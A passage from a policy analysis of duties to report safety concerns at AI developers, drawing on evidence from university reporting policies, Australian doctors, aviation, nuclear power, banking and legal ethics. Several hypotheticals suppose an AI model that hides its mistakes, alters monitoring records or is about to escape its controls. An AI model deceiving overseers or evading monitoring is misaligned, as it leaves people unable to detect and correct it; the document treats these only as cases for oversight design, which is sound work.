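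The constitutional doctrine concerns government action, so a private company's reporting policy can't chill speech in that legal sense. But the policy can deter people just as effectively, because a company can usually dismiss an employee much faster than a state can fine her.

Fear of punishment may also explain only part of the effect. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, proposes that people who are unsure how to behave tend to conform to what they think others expect. An engineer who says nothing in a meeting is probably quiet because nobody else is speaking, not because he has calculated the expected punishment. If Penney is right, a duty to report could also encourage speech by making reports look normal.

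### Four ways a duty can reduce speech

*Colleagues stop confiding in each other.* Suppose an engineer thinks he may have disabled a safety monitor by mistake and wants to ask a friend on the safety team. If she must report what he says, asking her amounts to reporting himself, so he waits until he is certain, and by then the monitor may have been off for a month.

*Staff avoid learning or writing down what they would have to report.* A researcher who suspects that a model hides its mistakes can skip an optional test, or call a colleague instead of sending a message about it. American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But this doctrine would rarely apply to a busy researcher who chose to run a different test.

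*People who miss a deadline for reporting cannot safely speak later.* Suppose an employee missed her deadline and now regrets it. Let *F* be the sanction for her silence and *q* the chance that someone will discover it anyway. If she stays quiet, her expected loss is *q* × *F*. If she speaks up, she reveals her own breach and loses all of *F*, so her expected loss rises by (1 − *q*) × *F*. With a sanction equivalent to losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of discovery, the increase is $90,000. A heavier sanction makes her more likely to report on time, but less likely to report after missing the deadline. A company could promise not to punish late reports, but staff would then have less reason to be prompt. No study appears to have tested how much this effect matters.

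*Defensive reports swamp serious ones.* If a company punishes employees for failing to report but not for filing trivial reports, a sensible employee reports everything. The safety team then has to find a report of altered monitoring records among hundreds of reports of rude chatbots.

Retaliation also silences people, but it does so by making them fear punishment for reporting. A duty to report can silence people even at a company that never punishes anyone for making a report.

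| Problem | What people fear | Would a perfect ban on punishing reporters solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Punishment for reporting | Yes |
| Colleagues stop confiding | A report about them that somebody else has to make | No |
| Staff avoid knowledge and records | Punishment for not reporting what they know | No |
| Past silence continues | Punishment for having reported late | No |
| Defensive reports swamp serious ones | Punishment for leaving something out | No |

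One event can cause both kinds of chill. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 are right about the company's motives, their former colleagues have reason to fear retaliation. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who don't know exactly which rule the three broke may stop talking to evaluators, as Schauer's account would predict.

### How far confidences can fall before a duty backfires

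In an invented example, staff at an AI developer have 100 safety concerns in one year. They confide 40 of them to colleagues, who voluntarily pass on 30% of those, or 12, to the safety team. The company then introduces a duty to report, and colleagues pass on 90% of what they hear.

If staff still confide 40 concerns, the safety team now gets 36 reports, up from 12. If they confide only 10, it gets nine. The duty yields more reports than before only if staff still confide more than about 13 concerns (12 ÷ 0.9), or a third of the original 40.

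That margin, which seems comfortable, depends on how much colleagues passed on before the duty. At a company where they already passed on 60%, the safety team would have started with 24 reports, and the same duty would no longer increase that number if confidences fell by one-third, to about 27. The duty helps most where staff hear about problems but don't report them.

The example leaves out concerns that staff report directly, and a duty would probably produce more of those. It also gives every concern equal weight. People will probably stop confiding the concerns that embarrass or incriminate them, such as the disabled monitor, so a company could receive more reports but know less about its worst problems. It would also lose conversations that might have solved a problem without any report.

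A duty to report can also produce more reports than a safety team can investigate. Suppose that 3 of the 12 voluntary reports were serious and that the team has time to investigate 30 a year. It investigates all 12 and finds all 3 serious problems. Under the duty, anxious staff send 120 reports, of which 6 are serious. If the team cannot tell at first glance which ones matter, it investigates 30 at random and finds an average of 1.5 serious problems. It finds half as many as before, even though it receives twice as many serious reports. Better sorting or more investigators would help, so this is partly a problem of staffing.

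### Experiments with duties, fines and rewards

Researchers know much more about whether a duty to report makes people pass information on than about whether it stops people confiding. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) compared rewards, protections, duties to report, and liability for failing to report, using a series of experimental surveys with a representative panel of over 2,000 employees. In some cases, offering whistleblowers money reduced reporting of illegal conduct, apparently because payment can crowd out a moral motive.

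The surveys measured what employees said they would do, and people may overstate how well they would behave. Feldman and Lobel themselves found signs of a "holier-than-thou effect", roughly a tendency to think oneself more principled than other people.

In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could report misconduct to an authority with the power to punish it. Fines for insiders who kept quiet, rewards, and even simple commands to report all made reports more likely. This suggests that a duty can influence people partly by making clear what is expected of them, which fits Penney's theory better than a theory based only on fear.

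Other experiments have found mixed results from paying people to report. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found that rewards significantly increased whistleblowing in the laboratory without substantially weakening people's concern for social approval. But *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021), a field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education, found that moral concerns could reverse the effect of a reward. People may refuse to report a colleague if they think it is wrong to be paid for harming him. An AI developer would probably meet the same reluctance if it offered engineers a bonus for each colleague they reported.

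The closest experimental evidence on swamping comes from a study of whistleblower protection rather than duties to report. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) found that protection led to more reports in the laboratory, but not to the improvements in detection and deterrence that their theory predicted. Unfounded claims and less informative reports did not fully explain this shortfall. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a reporting system by the number of reports it receives.

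Rewards can also attract weak reports. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large successful cases. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), SEC awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and one explanation is closer scrutiny of claims, including frivolous ones. A duty to report gives people a different motive for sending weak reports, which is to protect themselves, but an official has to read the reports in either case.

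These experiments study people who already know about misconduct or can observe it. They help estimate the rise from 30% to 90% in the invented example. But they can't show how many of the 40 confidences people would still share under a duty to report, and the silencing argument depends on that number.

### Universities that compel staff to report

Many American universities require employees to report any sexual assault that a student tells them about, even if the student asks them not to. For a 2018 article, Kathryn Holland, Lilia Cortina and Jennifer Freyd analysed a stratified random sample of 150 university policies and found that the great majority required most or all employees to report. Freyd's *Scholarly and Scientific Research Relevant to Required Reporting* summarises the article.

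They then reviewed the existing research and found limited evidence for the supposed benefits of these policies. Some findings suggested that the policies harm survivors, employees and institutions. "We lack evidence that mandatory reporting is safe and effective," Freyd said in the University of Oregon's *Study challenges reasoning behind sexual assault policies*.

A lack of evidence that a policy works does not show that it silences people. The 150 policies show how common compelled reporting is, but they don't measure how many students would have confided in a professor without it. To measure that, researchers would need to compare disclosures at similar universities with and without the duty, or before and after it was introduced. The comparison is difficult because few universities lack such a duty.

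Studies of what people want are somewhat more informative. In *A mixed method examination of support*, Holland (2025) cites evidence that survivors, and professionals such as victim advocates, prefer that staff report only with the survivor's consent. Some universities have adopted this policy, but it is rare. A student who dislikes compelled reporting may still tell a professor, so these preferences don't show how many students would keep quiet.

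Research on psychotherapy comes closer to measuring whether people confide less. The review *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* cites American studies in which people were less likely to disclose abuse or suicidal thoughts if they knew about the duty to report. It describes similar reluctance among adolescents in India, where all adults must report child sexual abuse. These findings support the claim that people stop confiding, although someone describing abuse to a therapist has much more at stake personally than an engineer describing a software fault.

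One alternative suggested by Holland, Cortina and Freyd would let a student create a time-stamped record of an assault and decide later whether to request an investigation, according to Medical Xpress' *Reasoning behind campus sexual assault policies challenged by psychologists* (2018). The university would advance the report automatically if another student named the same perpetrator.

An AI developer could adapt this for staff who are unsure. An engineer could file a dated note saying that a manager had pressed her to skip a test, and the company would open it only if she agreed or a colleague made a similar complaint. The date would also help her prove later that she had not invented the story after a quarrel. But the system would work poorly for urgent dangers, because a warning that a model may be about to escape its controls should not wait for a second complaint.

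### Australian doctors who fear their own doctors

Australia offers something close to a natural experiment. Since 2010, doctors there have had to notify the regulator, now called Ahpra, if they reasonably believe that another health practitioner has put the public at risk in one of four ways, which Ahpra's *Making a mandatory notification* lists as impairment, intoxication while practising, sexual misconduct and a significant departure from professional standards. The duty also applies to a doctor's own doctor, except in Western Australia, which exempts practitioners who learn of the problem while treating the person.

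In *Mandatory reporting of health professionals* (2014), Goiran, Kay and colleagues argued that the rest of the country should adopt the exemption. They feared that without it, sick doctors would avoid treatment, leaving their patients less safe. Goiran was a member of Western Australia's parliament, and one of his co-authors worked for a medical insurer, so their article is advocacy as well as research.

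In a 2013 survey by Beyond Blue, an Australian mental health organisation, 34.3% of the 12,252 doctors who responded cited the effect on their registration and right to practise as a barrier to seeking mental health treatment. More cited a lack of confidentiality (52.5%) and embarrassment (37.4%). Fewer than three in ten of the doctors invited took part, and those with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Doctors might also fear for their registration without a mandatory reporting rule, because anyone can report them voluntarily.

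Goiran and colleagues also quoted a medical association leader who said in November 2010 that calls to a Queensland doctors' helpline had fallen by 50% since the law took effect. The claim covered only a few months, and helpline calls can fall for many reasons. Goiran and colleagues conceded that call numbers are difficult to interpret and that nobody could isolate the law's effect, because Australia had introduced other major reforms at the same time.

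Later figures suggest that doctors' fears greatly exceed the actual risk. *Health Impairment Notifications About Doctors to the Australian Medical Regulator, 2012–2022* (Bismark, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) covers 112,677 doctors registered outside New South Wales over ten years. The regulator received 1,732 notifications about doctors' health, but only 105 were mandatory reports by the doctors' own treating practitioners, with fewer than 20 in any year. Of the health notifications that reached a final decision, 60.6% led to no further action.

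These numbers may be low because most sick doctors manage their illness safely, so the duty seldom applies, or because doctors who would have triggered the duty stayed away from treatment, so nobody was in a position to report them. Bismark and colleagues cannot distinguish between the two, since the regulator has no notification for a person who never seeks treatment.

Legislators tried to reassure doctors by raising the threshold at which practitioners outside Western Australia must report doctors they treat. Meridian Lawyers date the change to March 2020. Many doctors apparently remain afraid. Pickett and Robson (2025), in *Mandatory reporting*, call the fear of being reported by one's own doctor "largely unfounded", but say it is one of the concerns that their employer, a medical insurer, hears most often. They point out that the legal definition of an impairment, read literally, could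 include a headache. According to the consultation described in *The Essential Network (TEN)*, some health workers think that talking to a mental health professional risks a report.

Schauer's theory helps to explain why even a small and poorly understood risk may keep a doctor away if he thinks he would lose his career. A higher threshold for reporting helps little if he has not read the guidelines or does not trust a colleague to apply them correctly.

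Some evidence counts against a severe chilling effect. *Differences in Coping Strategies and Help-Seeking Behaviours* cites a Beyond Blue study in which doctors were more likely than other Australians to seek help for their mental health. The law evidently does not deter most doctors from seeking help, but it could still deter some, since doctors may seek help more often simply because they need more treatment or have easier access to it.

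Western Australia should provide the best test. If its exemption encourages treatment, doctors there should seek help sooner than doctors in similar states, but no such comparison appears to exist. There is better evidence that the exemption does little harm. The Australian Medical Association reported in InSight+ (2015) that a government review had found no sign that it weakened the Medical Board's ability to protect patients, although the association supported the exemption and so is not a neutral source. According to *Mandatory reporting* (Breen and Jones, 2019), the independent reviewer recommended in 2015 that the other states copy the exemption, but health ministers declined.

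The regulator can hardly have lost many reports because of the exemption. Goiran and colleagues record that treating practitioners made only 10 of the 4,709 notifications about doctors in 2012–13. If so few reports come from the people doctors most need to confide in, legislators lose little by exempting those people. The missing reports could be unusually serious, but Western Australian doctors may still report a dangerous patient voluntarily.

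### What staff at AI companies say

No published survey appears to show how AI staff would react to a duty to report. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, but no results appear to be public.

AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, reported in *Call on AI companies*, found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One reason for distrust, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, is that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. These findings mostly concern ignorance and fear of retaliation. Requiring staff to use a channel they distrust might lead them to learn how it works,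 but it would not make them trust it.

AIWI has also examined six cases in which an AI whistleblower's identity is public. In all six, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company. A duty to report internally would have added little, because these employees had already done so voluntarily. But the six cases are a poor sample for studying silence, because they exclude people who told nobody, such as the engineer who disabled the monitor.

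### How a duty can make speaking easier

A duty to report can also remove a social obstacle to speaking. An employee who volunteers a report about a friend's mistake may look disloyal or ambitious, but less so if the rules require the report. The duty also gives her a reason to raise the matter again when a busy manager ignores her, because she needs a record that she reported it.

Schmolke and Utikal's laboratory results support the idea that a requirement can prompt people to report, since even a simple command had an effect. Fiorin's results support it indirectly, because if being paid makes reporting a colleague feel wrong, an unpaid obligation may give people a more respectable reason to do it. None of this shows directly that colleagues resent a required report less than a voluntary one.

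Australian doctors do make reports under their duty to report. Employers and colleagues who were not treating the doctor made 380 of the 536 mandatory health notifications that Bismark and colleagues counted. Many of them might have reported without a duty, though, since more than two-thirds of all health notifications were voluntary. A duty also achieves little if people ignore it, and many American doctors don't report an impaired colleague when they are supposed to.

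The argument works best for an employee who already knows something important and wants permission to say it. It doesn't help the engineer who is deciding whether to tell her. A company can make it easier for him to speak by promising not to punish honest mistakes, as aviation regulators do in some circumstances, but the promise has to cover the person who made the mistake as well as the person who reports it.

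### What carries over to AI laboratories

Doctors and engineers both learn by discussing mistakes with colleagues. Goiran and colleagues recount that when New Zealand considered a duty to report incompetent doctors, a critic named Coates warned that doctors would become less open about their mistakes and would avoid situations in which they might have to report somebody. This is only a prediction, but AI staff have at least as much reason to behave that way, because their systems are unpredictable and it is often unclear whether a strange result is a danger, a bug or a badly designed test.

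The persistence of doctors' fears also suggests that an AI developer should define what staff must report in narrow, factual terms. "Report any model that alters monitoring records outside a test" leaves much less to guess than "report any suspected safety problem". Staff could then discuss vaguer worries without turning every conversation into evidence. A narrow duty would also reduce defensive reports, although it would miss some dangers that nobody had thought to list.

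An exemption like Western Australia's could also be useful. A developer could appoint a few experienced advisers who may report what they hear but do not have to. The engineer could ask one of them whether he had really disabled the monitor, and the adviser could persuade him to report it himself. This would be riskier at an AI developer than in medicine if a single unreported fault could kill thousands of people. The company could limit that risk by requiring advisers to report an imminent danger to life, as long as it told staff so in advance.

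Other parts of the evidence apply less well to AI developers' staff. A survivor of sexual assault has a strong claim to decide who learns about it, and compelled reporting can take control away from her a second time. An engineer has no comparable claim to decide whether the public learns about a dangerous model. A reporting duty also harms an engineer less directly than a sick doctor, because a doctor who keeps quiet may go without medical care, while an engineer who does so misses some useful advice.

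AI developers also have evidence that doesn't depend on anybody confiding. Software can record what a model did, so another researcher can read the logs even if the engineer responsible says nothing. If people confide less, developers should therefore lose less evidence about a model's behaviour than about managers' behaviour, since logs are unlikely to show that somebody asked a researcher to skip a test. But staff decide what software records and which logs to examine, so a duty that discourages them from looking could still leave a model's behaviour undetected.

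A company that adopts a duty to report could check whether staff have stopped confiding in each other by running an anonymous survey before and after the change. The survey could ask how many safety worries staff had in the past three months, how many they discussed with a colleague and how many they reported. If reports rose while discussions fell sharply, the company would know that the rise in reports overstated any improvement in safety.

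## Reporting duties in aviation, nuclear power and banking

Airlines, nuclear plants and banks also depend on staff to notice failures early, and lawmakers and regulators in all three industries have had to decide whether to punish employees who keep quiet. European aviation law requires individual workers to report, while American nuclear rules put the duty on companies and their senior officers. In 2015, British regulators considered imposing a reporting duty on every bank employee and decided against it.

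### A 72-hour duty on pilots, engineers and controllers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) lists the people who must report dangerous events in civil aviation. They include captains, engineers who design or maintain aircraft, air traffic controllers, and the ground crews who load, fuel and de-ice aeroplanes. Each must report within 72 hours of learning of an event, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. They normally report to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency.

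The duty covers only events that may pose a significant risk and belong to listed categories, such as near collisions, structural defects, fuel problems and crew incapacitation. SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* notes that the European Commission set out the detailed list in a separate regulation in 2015. A mechanic who finds a crack in a wing can check the list to see whether he must report it. The list doesn't include general concerns, such as a badly run maintenance department, but he can report those through a voluntary system that his employer must also provide.

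If an airline's analysis finds a safety risk, the airline must send the authority any preliminary results within 30 days of the report, and should normally finish the analysis within three months. It must also regularly tell staff what it has done about reported problems. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, sets no deadline for answering a safety concern.

### How just culture works

The regulation protects people who report under a principle called just culture. Employers do not punish mistakes that are understandable given a person's training and experience, but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Article 16 turns the principle into rules:

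- An employer may not penalise an employee on the basis of information in a report.
- The state may not use the report against her in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- The state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that it knows about only because somebody reported it, although national criminal law takes precedence.
- The people who handle reports may reveal names to others in the company only where an investigation absolutely requires it, and national databases may not contain names at all.

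The ban on penalties protects everyone the report mentions, as well as its author. The same rule at AI developers would help the engineer who wanted to ask a friend whether he had disabled a safety monitor. His friend might still have to report the fault, but their employer could not normally use her report to punish him, so he would have much less reason to avoid asking her.

Workers lose these protections if they commit wilful misconduct. They also lose them if they show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility and either causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

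A 1990 accident helps show where protection for people who report their own mistakes might end. A British Airways maintenance manager replaced a cockpit windscreen using bolts that were mostly too narrow, because he had matched them by eye instead of looking up the part number. The windscreen blew out on the next flight and the rush of air pulled the captain halfway through the gap, but he survived because the crew held on to him. Suppose a mechanic today made the same mistake, noticed it the next morning and reported it before take-off. He would probably keep his protection, since he believed that the bolts matched and so did not knowingly run a risk. An investigator could reply that every trained engineer knows the risk of not checking part numbers. If the mechanic had known the bolts were wrong and signed off the work to get home on time, he would clearly lose his protection.

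The employer makes that judgement first, which gives it some room to abuse the exceptions. Each EU country must therefore name a body that staff can complain to, and nobody may penalise them for complaining. The regulation does not stop injured passengers from suing.

National governments set the penalties for failing to report. An employee who intentionally stays silent can also lose her protection if a colleague's report mentions her. This gives her a reason to report first, but someone who has already missed the deadline may still be safer saying nothing.

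Denmark's experience suggests that a duty to report need not silence people if it comes with strong protection. A Danish law of 2001 combined mandatory reporting with confidentiality and immunity from punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, said it received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so the extra reports included serious incidents as well as trivial ones. The figures do not separate the effect of the duty from that of the immunity.

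Article 16 covers only reports made through the official systems, so it does not protect a pilot who tells a newspaper that her airline is careless. She would have to seek protection under another law, such as the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers transport safety. The regulation's confidentiality rules bind governments, companies and the EU agency, and do not expressly forbid her to describe what she saw. Outsiders would struggle to check her story, because the only figures governments must publish are anonymised and aggregated.

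### The voluntary American system

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

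The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, agreed to fund a system for sharing safety warnings but asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from using the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It is voluntary, and anyone may use it.

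An analyst reads each report and removes details that could identify the person who wrote it. NASA then publishes some reports in a searchable database and sends alerts to organisations that can correct a hazard. It passes information to authorities who can investigate, but does not itself check whether reports are true, as its *ASRS Database Online* states.

The immunity is narrower than many pilots might hope. The FAA may not use these reports as evidence against their authors, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

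1. She reported the event to NASA within 10 days.
2. The violation was inadvertent.
3. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
4. The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received over 2.3 million aviation safety reports and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. A similar system for AI would need many paid expert readers.

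These numbers show that many people will report without a duty to do so, but not how many incidents go unreported. Pilots also have a selfish motive to report, since a pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude can protect her licence by filing a form. NASA credits the reports with contributing to several safety measures, including a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions at critical moments, though it concedes that nobody can count the accidents a reporting system prevents.

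A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA can also criticise her airline publicly, because the reporting system does not require her to stay silent. But the immunity binds only the FAA, so her airline could still discipline her for the mistake or the criticism unless a union contract, a separate safety programme or another law prevented it. The federal statute for aviation whistleblowers protects reports of violations to employers and the federal government, but not to newspapers.

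### Nuclear power: a duty for officers and protection for staff

American nuclear law separates the people who must report from the people who may. The rules usually called Part 21, in eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), cover companies that build or run nuclear facilities or supply their safety-related parts. They work in three steps:

1. When a company discovers a departure from technical requirements or a breach of the rules, it has 60 days to decide whether this could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. If it needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report.
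2. If the company finds a reportable problem, it must tell a director or "responsible officer" within five working days. A responsible officer is the president, a vice-president or someone else with executive authority over the work.
3. That person must make sure the NRC receives an initial notice within two days and a written one within 30.

A director or officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC risks a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes.

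Part 21 also specifies when discovery occurs, which SB 53 leaves open. The 60 days begin when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem. That date is easier to establish than when someone read a particular log, but a company that is slow to write things down gets more time.

Part 21 does not require an ordinary engineer to contact the NRC. She may still report a suspected defect, and the NRC offers to pay for the telephone call and will withhold her identity as far as the law allows.

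Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers from retaliation. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice, Congress added the protection in 1978 because it felt strongly that these workers should be able to contact the regulator safely. The section also covers workers who tell their employer about a violation, refuse illegal work after explaining why it is illegal, or testify before Congress. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement, back pay and compensation. Complaints are subject to the same two-step test of proof that SB 53 uses. The section does not protect an employee who deliberately causes a violation without her employer's direction.

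Section 211 also separates the safety question from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a hazard because the engineer has a retaliation case pending. If she loses that case, the NRC may not treat the result as evidence that the hazard does not exist. A similar rule would help at AI developers, where a dispute over why somebody lost her job can easily displace the question of whether she was right.

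The NRC's own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, explicitly protects employees who give information to the NRC. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011) lets the agency fine an employer that retaliates or revoke its licence, which is a much greater threat than California's $10,000 penalty. It also forbids employment and settlement agreements that "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. The eCFR text of a parallel section contained the same ban in July 2026.

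Part 21 puts the penalty for silence on people who have the power to stop the work. An engineer who calls the NRC late is therefore not admitting to a breach, and colleagues can confide in her without obliging her to report them to the government. If she tells a vice-president about a serious defect, he has a personal reason not to ignore her.

Officers may try to protect themselves by not finding out about problems. Part 21 is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to adopt procedures for evaluating problems and informing an officer. But those procedures depend on staff, so a company may order engineers to record every fault and punish those who don't. Company policy can then put the duty back on individuals, as it can at an AI developer. The NRC has nonetheless kept this approach in newer licensing rules, under which a licence holder notifies the agency through a director, officer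 or designated person (eCFR).

The law is less clear on whether a nuclear engineer may safely criticise her employer in public. Section 211 does not mention the press, but it ends with a general clause protecting help with any "other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear statutes. The Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* lists ensuring the flow of information among those purposes, which supports a broad reading. In *Donovan v. R. D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal court in Kansas held that workplace-safety law could protect an employee who had spoken to a reporter. A court that followed the stricter approach in *Tides v. Boeing* might disagree. Either way, an engineer who revealed a specific safety violation would have a better case than one who only called the plant badly managed. A non-disparagement clause limited to such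 opinions might well be lawful.

### Why British regulators rejected a duty for every bank employee

After a series of banking scandals, a British parliamentary commission recommended in 2013 that banks' employment contracts and staff handbooks refer to a "duty" to blow the whistle internally. In *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (2015), the two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), considered adding the duty to their own rules for individuals or requiring banks to write it into contracts, but proposed to do neither.

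The regulators concluded that each individual should decide whether to speak up, and gave two reasons. Employees might feel that they faced a penalty whatever they did, and worried employees might overwhelm whistleblowing services with "defensive reports of little value". Firms, trade unions and trade bodies had expressed similar misgivings in informal discussions.

The regulators offered no data to support these predictions. Britain's money-laundering rules, which they left in place, lend some support to the fear of defensive reports. Bank staff who fail to report a suspicion of money laundering can go to prison. The authorities received more than 460,000 reports in the year to March 2018, and in 2019 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found that many were of poor quality. But that duty covers mere suspicion, so its record is weak evidence against a duty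 limited to a short list of clear events.

The FCA's *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (October 2015) confirmed that the regulators would impose no reporting duty on staff. They instead put duties on the larger banks, the main investment firms and insurers. A firm had to accept concerns from anyone on any subject, give a senior figure responsibility for its whistleblowing system, and inform the FCA if it lost a tribunal case to a whistleblower. It also had to tell its British staff about the regulators' own whistleblowing services, which they could use at any stage without going to the firm first.

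The rules also required firms to state in new settlement agreements that the agreements did not prevent protected disclosures. The FCA's suggested wording covered matters that the employee had already disclosed to someone else, so an employee who told her manager would not lose the right to tell the regulator. Firms could no longer ask departing staff to declare that they knew of nothing they could disclose. An employee who signed such a declaration and later blew the whistle risked being sued for making a false statement.

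Banks could still impose a reporting duty on their staff. One respondent to the consultation said that staff often had a contractual obligation to report breaches of company policy. The FCA replied that such an employee might want the firm to record her name, presumably so that she could prove she had complied. Under rules that took effect in March 2016, senior managers must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. Banking therefore has much the same division as nuclear power.

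The regulators declined to impose a reporting duty on bank staff, but this did not leave staff free to criticise their banks. Some respondents wanted a ban on gagging clauses, but the final rules prohibited only measures intended to prevent protected disclosures. An employee who wants to tell a newspaper that her bank is careless must rely on Britain's general whistleblower law, which protects disclosures of information under strict conditions.

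The money-laundering rules also require secrecy. A bank employee who learns that a colleague has reported a customer commits a crime if she reveals the report and doing so is likely to harm an investigation. Legislators had a good reason for this rule, since a criminal who is warned can move his money. But it shows how easily they can combine a duty to report to the authorities with a ban on telling anyone else.

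### What an AI rule could copy

| Rules | Who must report | Protection for individuals | Protection for public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | Named workers and their employers | No penalties based on a report, except for wilful or very serious failures | None |
| US voluntary aviation system | Nobody | FAA waives penalties for some inadvertent violations | None |
| US nuclear power | Companies, directors and responsible officers | Claim against retaliation; agreements may not discourage reports | Unclear |
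| UK banking | Firms and senior managers; all staff for money laundering | General whistleblower law, plus limits on settlement agreements | Only for disclosures that meet strict conditions |

An AI rule could start with a list of reportable events, as in aviation, that staff could check against their logs. A regulator could update the list as new kinds of failure appeared, and a voluntary system could collect reports of everything else.

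Reports should go to a body that staff do not fear and the company does not control. Like NASA, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has technical staff and cannot fine anyone. But it depends on developers for access to their models, so it might hesitate to upset them.

Immunity needs more adaptation to work for AI. The FAA's promise of immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can take away their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and fear their managers instead, so the European ban on penalties by employers would suit them better. An AI version of that ban should also protect the colleague who made the mistake, but it should exclude deliberate sabotage and obvious recklessness.

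Finally, no reporting channel should be exclusive. A contract could include a sentence like the FCA's, confirming that an employee who has told her manager may still tell a public authority. None of the three industries goes much beyond this. Copying their systems would leave the researcher's post about her careless employer as risky as before, so a legislator who also wanted to protect public criticism would have to add a separate rule.

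### What AI does not yet have

Aviation regulators could write a detailed list of reportable incidents because people have investigated crashes for a century and broadly agree on what a near collision is. AI developers have no comparable agreement, and California and the EU appear to classify the Hugging Face breach differently. This is an argument for collecting voluntary reports first and using them to write a list for AI.

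AI also lacks a regulator like the NRC, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and can revoke a licence. In California, AI incident reports go to an emergency services office. If nobody there can tell a dangerous case of deception from a badly designed test, most reports will be filed without being acted on.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI. A pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify because thousands of others fly similar aircraft on similar routes. If an agency published an account of altered monitoring records with the names removed, the researcher's manager might still recognise her because so few people had seen the logs. An AI reporting system would therefore have to rely less on anonymity than aviation does, and more on an enforceable ban on punishing people who report.

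## Reporting duties of lawyers, doctors and engineers, and where the comparison with AI staff fails

Lawyers, doctors and engineers also have duties to report, but these come from belonging to a profession rather than from an industry's safety rules. A lawyer has this duty wherever she works, and her employer can't cancel it. A safety researcher whose managers would prefer her to keep quiet might want a duty like that. But the professions wrote these rules mostly to deal with dishonest or unfit colleagues, and the professions also restrict what their members may say.

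### When a lawyer must report another lawyer

American lawyers have had some responsibility to expose corrupt colleagues since 1908, when the American Bar Association (ABA) included one in its first national code of ethics. The ABA can't bind lawyers by itself. It drafts model rules, and the courts of each state decide which to adopt. The version of Model Rule 8.3 in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-508.3. Reporting professional misconduct* follows the ABA's text and works like this:

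1. A lawyer must *know* that another lawyer has broken the profession's rules. A suspicion is not enough.
2. The violation must raise "a substantial question" about that lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness.
3. She must then inform the appropriate authority, usually the state's disciplinary agency.
4. She need not do so if the report would reveal information that Rule 1.6 protects. That rule covers nearly everything she learns while representing a client, unless the client consents.

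Many states once required lawyers to report every violation, but this "proved to be unenforceable", according to the official comment on the rule. The duty still varies by state. California had none until August 2023. Under the State Bar of California's *Rule 8.3 Reporting Professional Misconduct* (2023), a lawyer must now report credible evidence of serious crimes or dishonesty, and may report other violations. Under Washington Courts' *RPC 8.3 Reporting Professional Misconduct*, a lawyer "should" report but is not required to.

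The best-known punishment for failing to report misconduct came in *In re Himmel* (1988). Tammy Forsberg's lawyer, John Casey, had kept the $35,000 settlement from her motorcycle accident, about $23,000 of which belonged to her. She hired a second lawyer, James Himmel, and told him to get her money back and do nothing else. He drafted an agreement under which Casey would pay her $75,000 and she would not start any criminal, civil or disciplinary action against him. Casey broke the agreement. Himmel eventually recovered $10,400 for her and took no fee.

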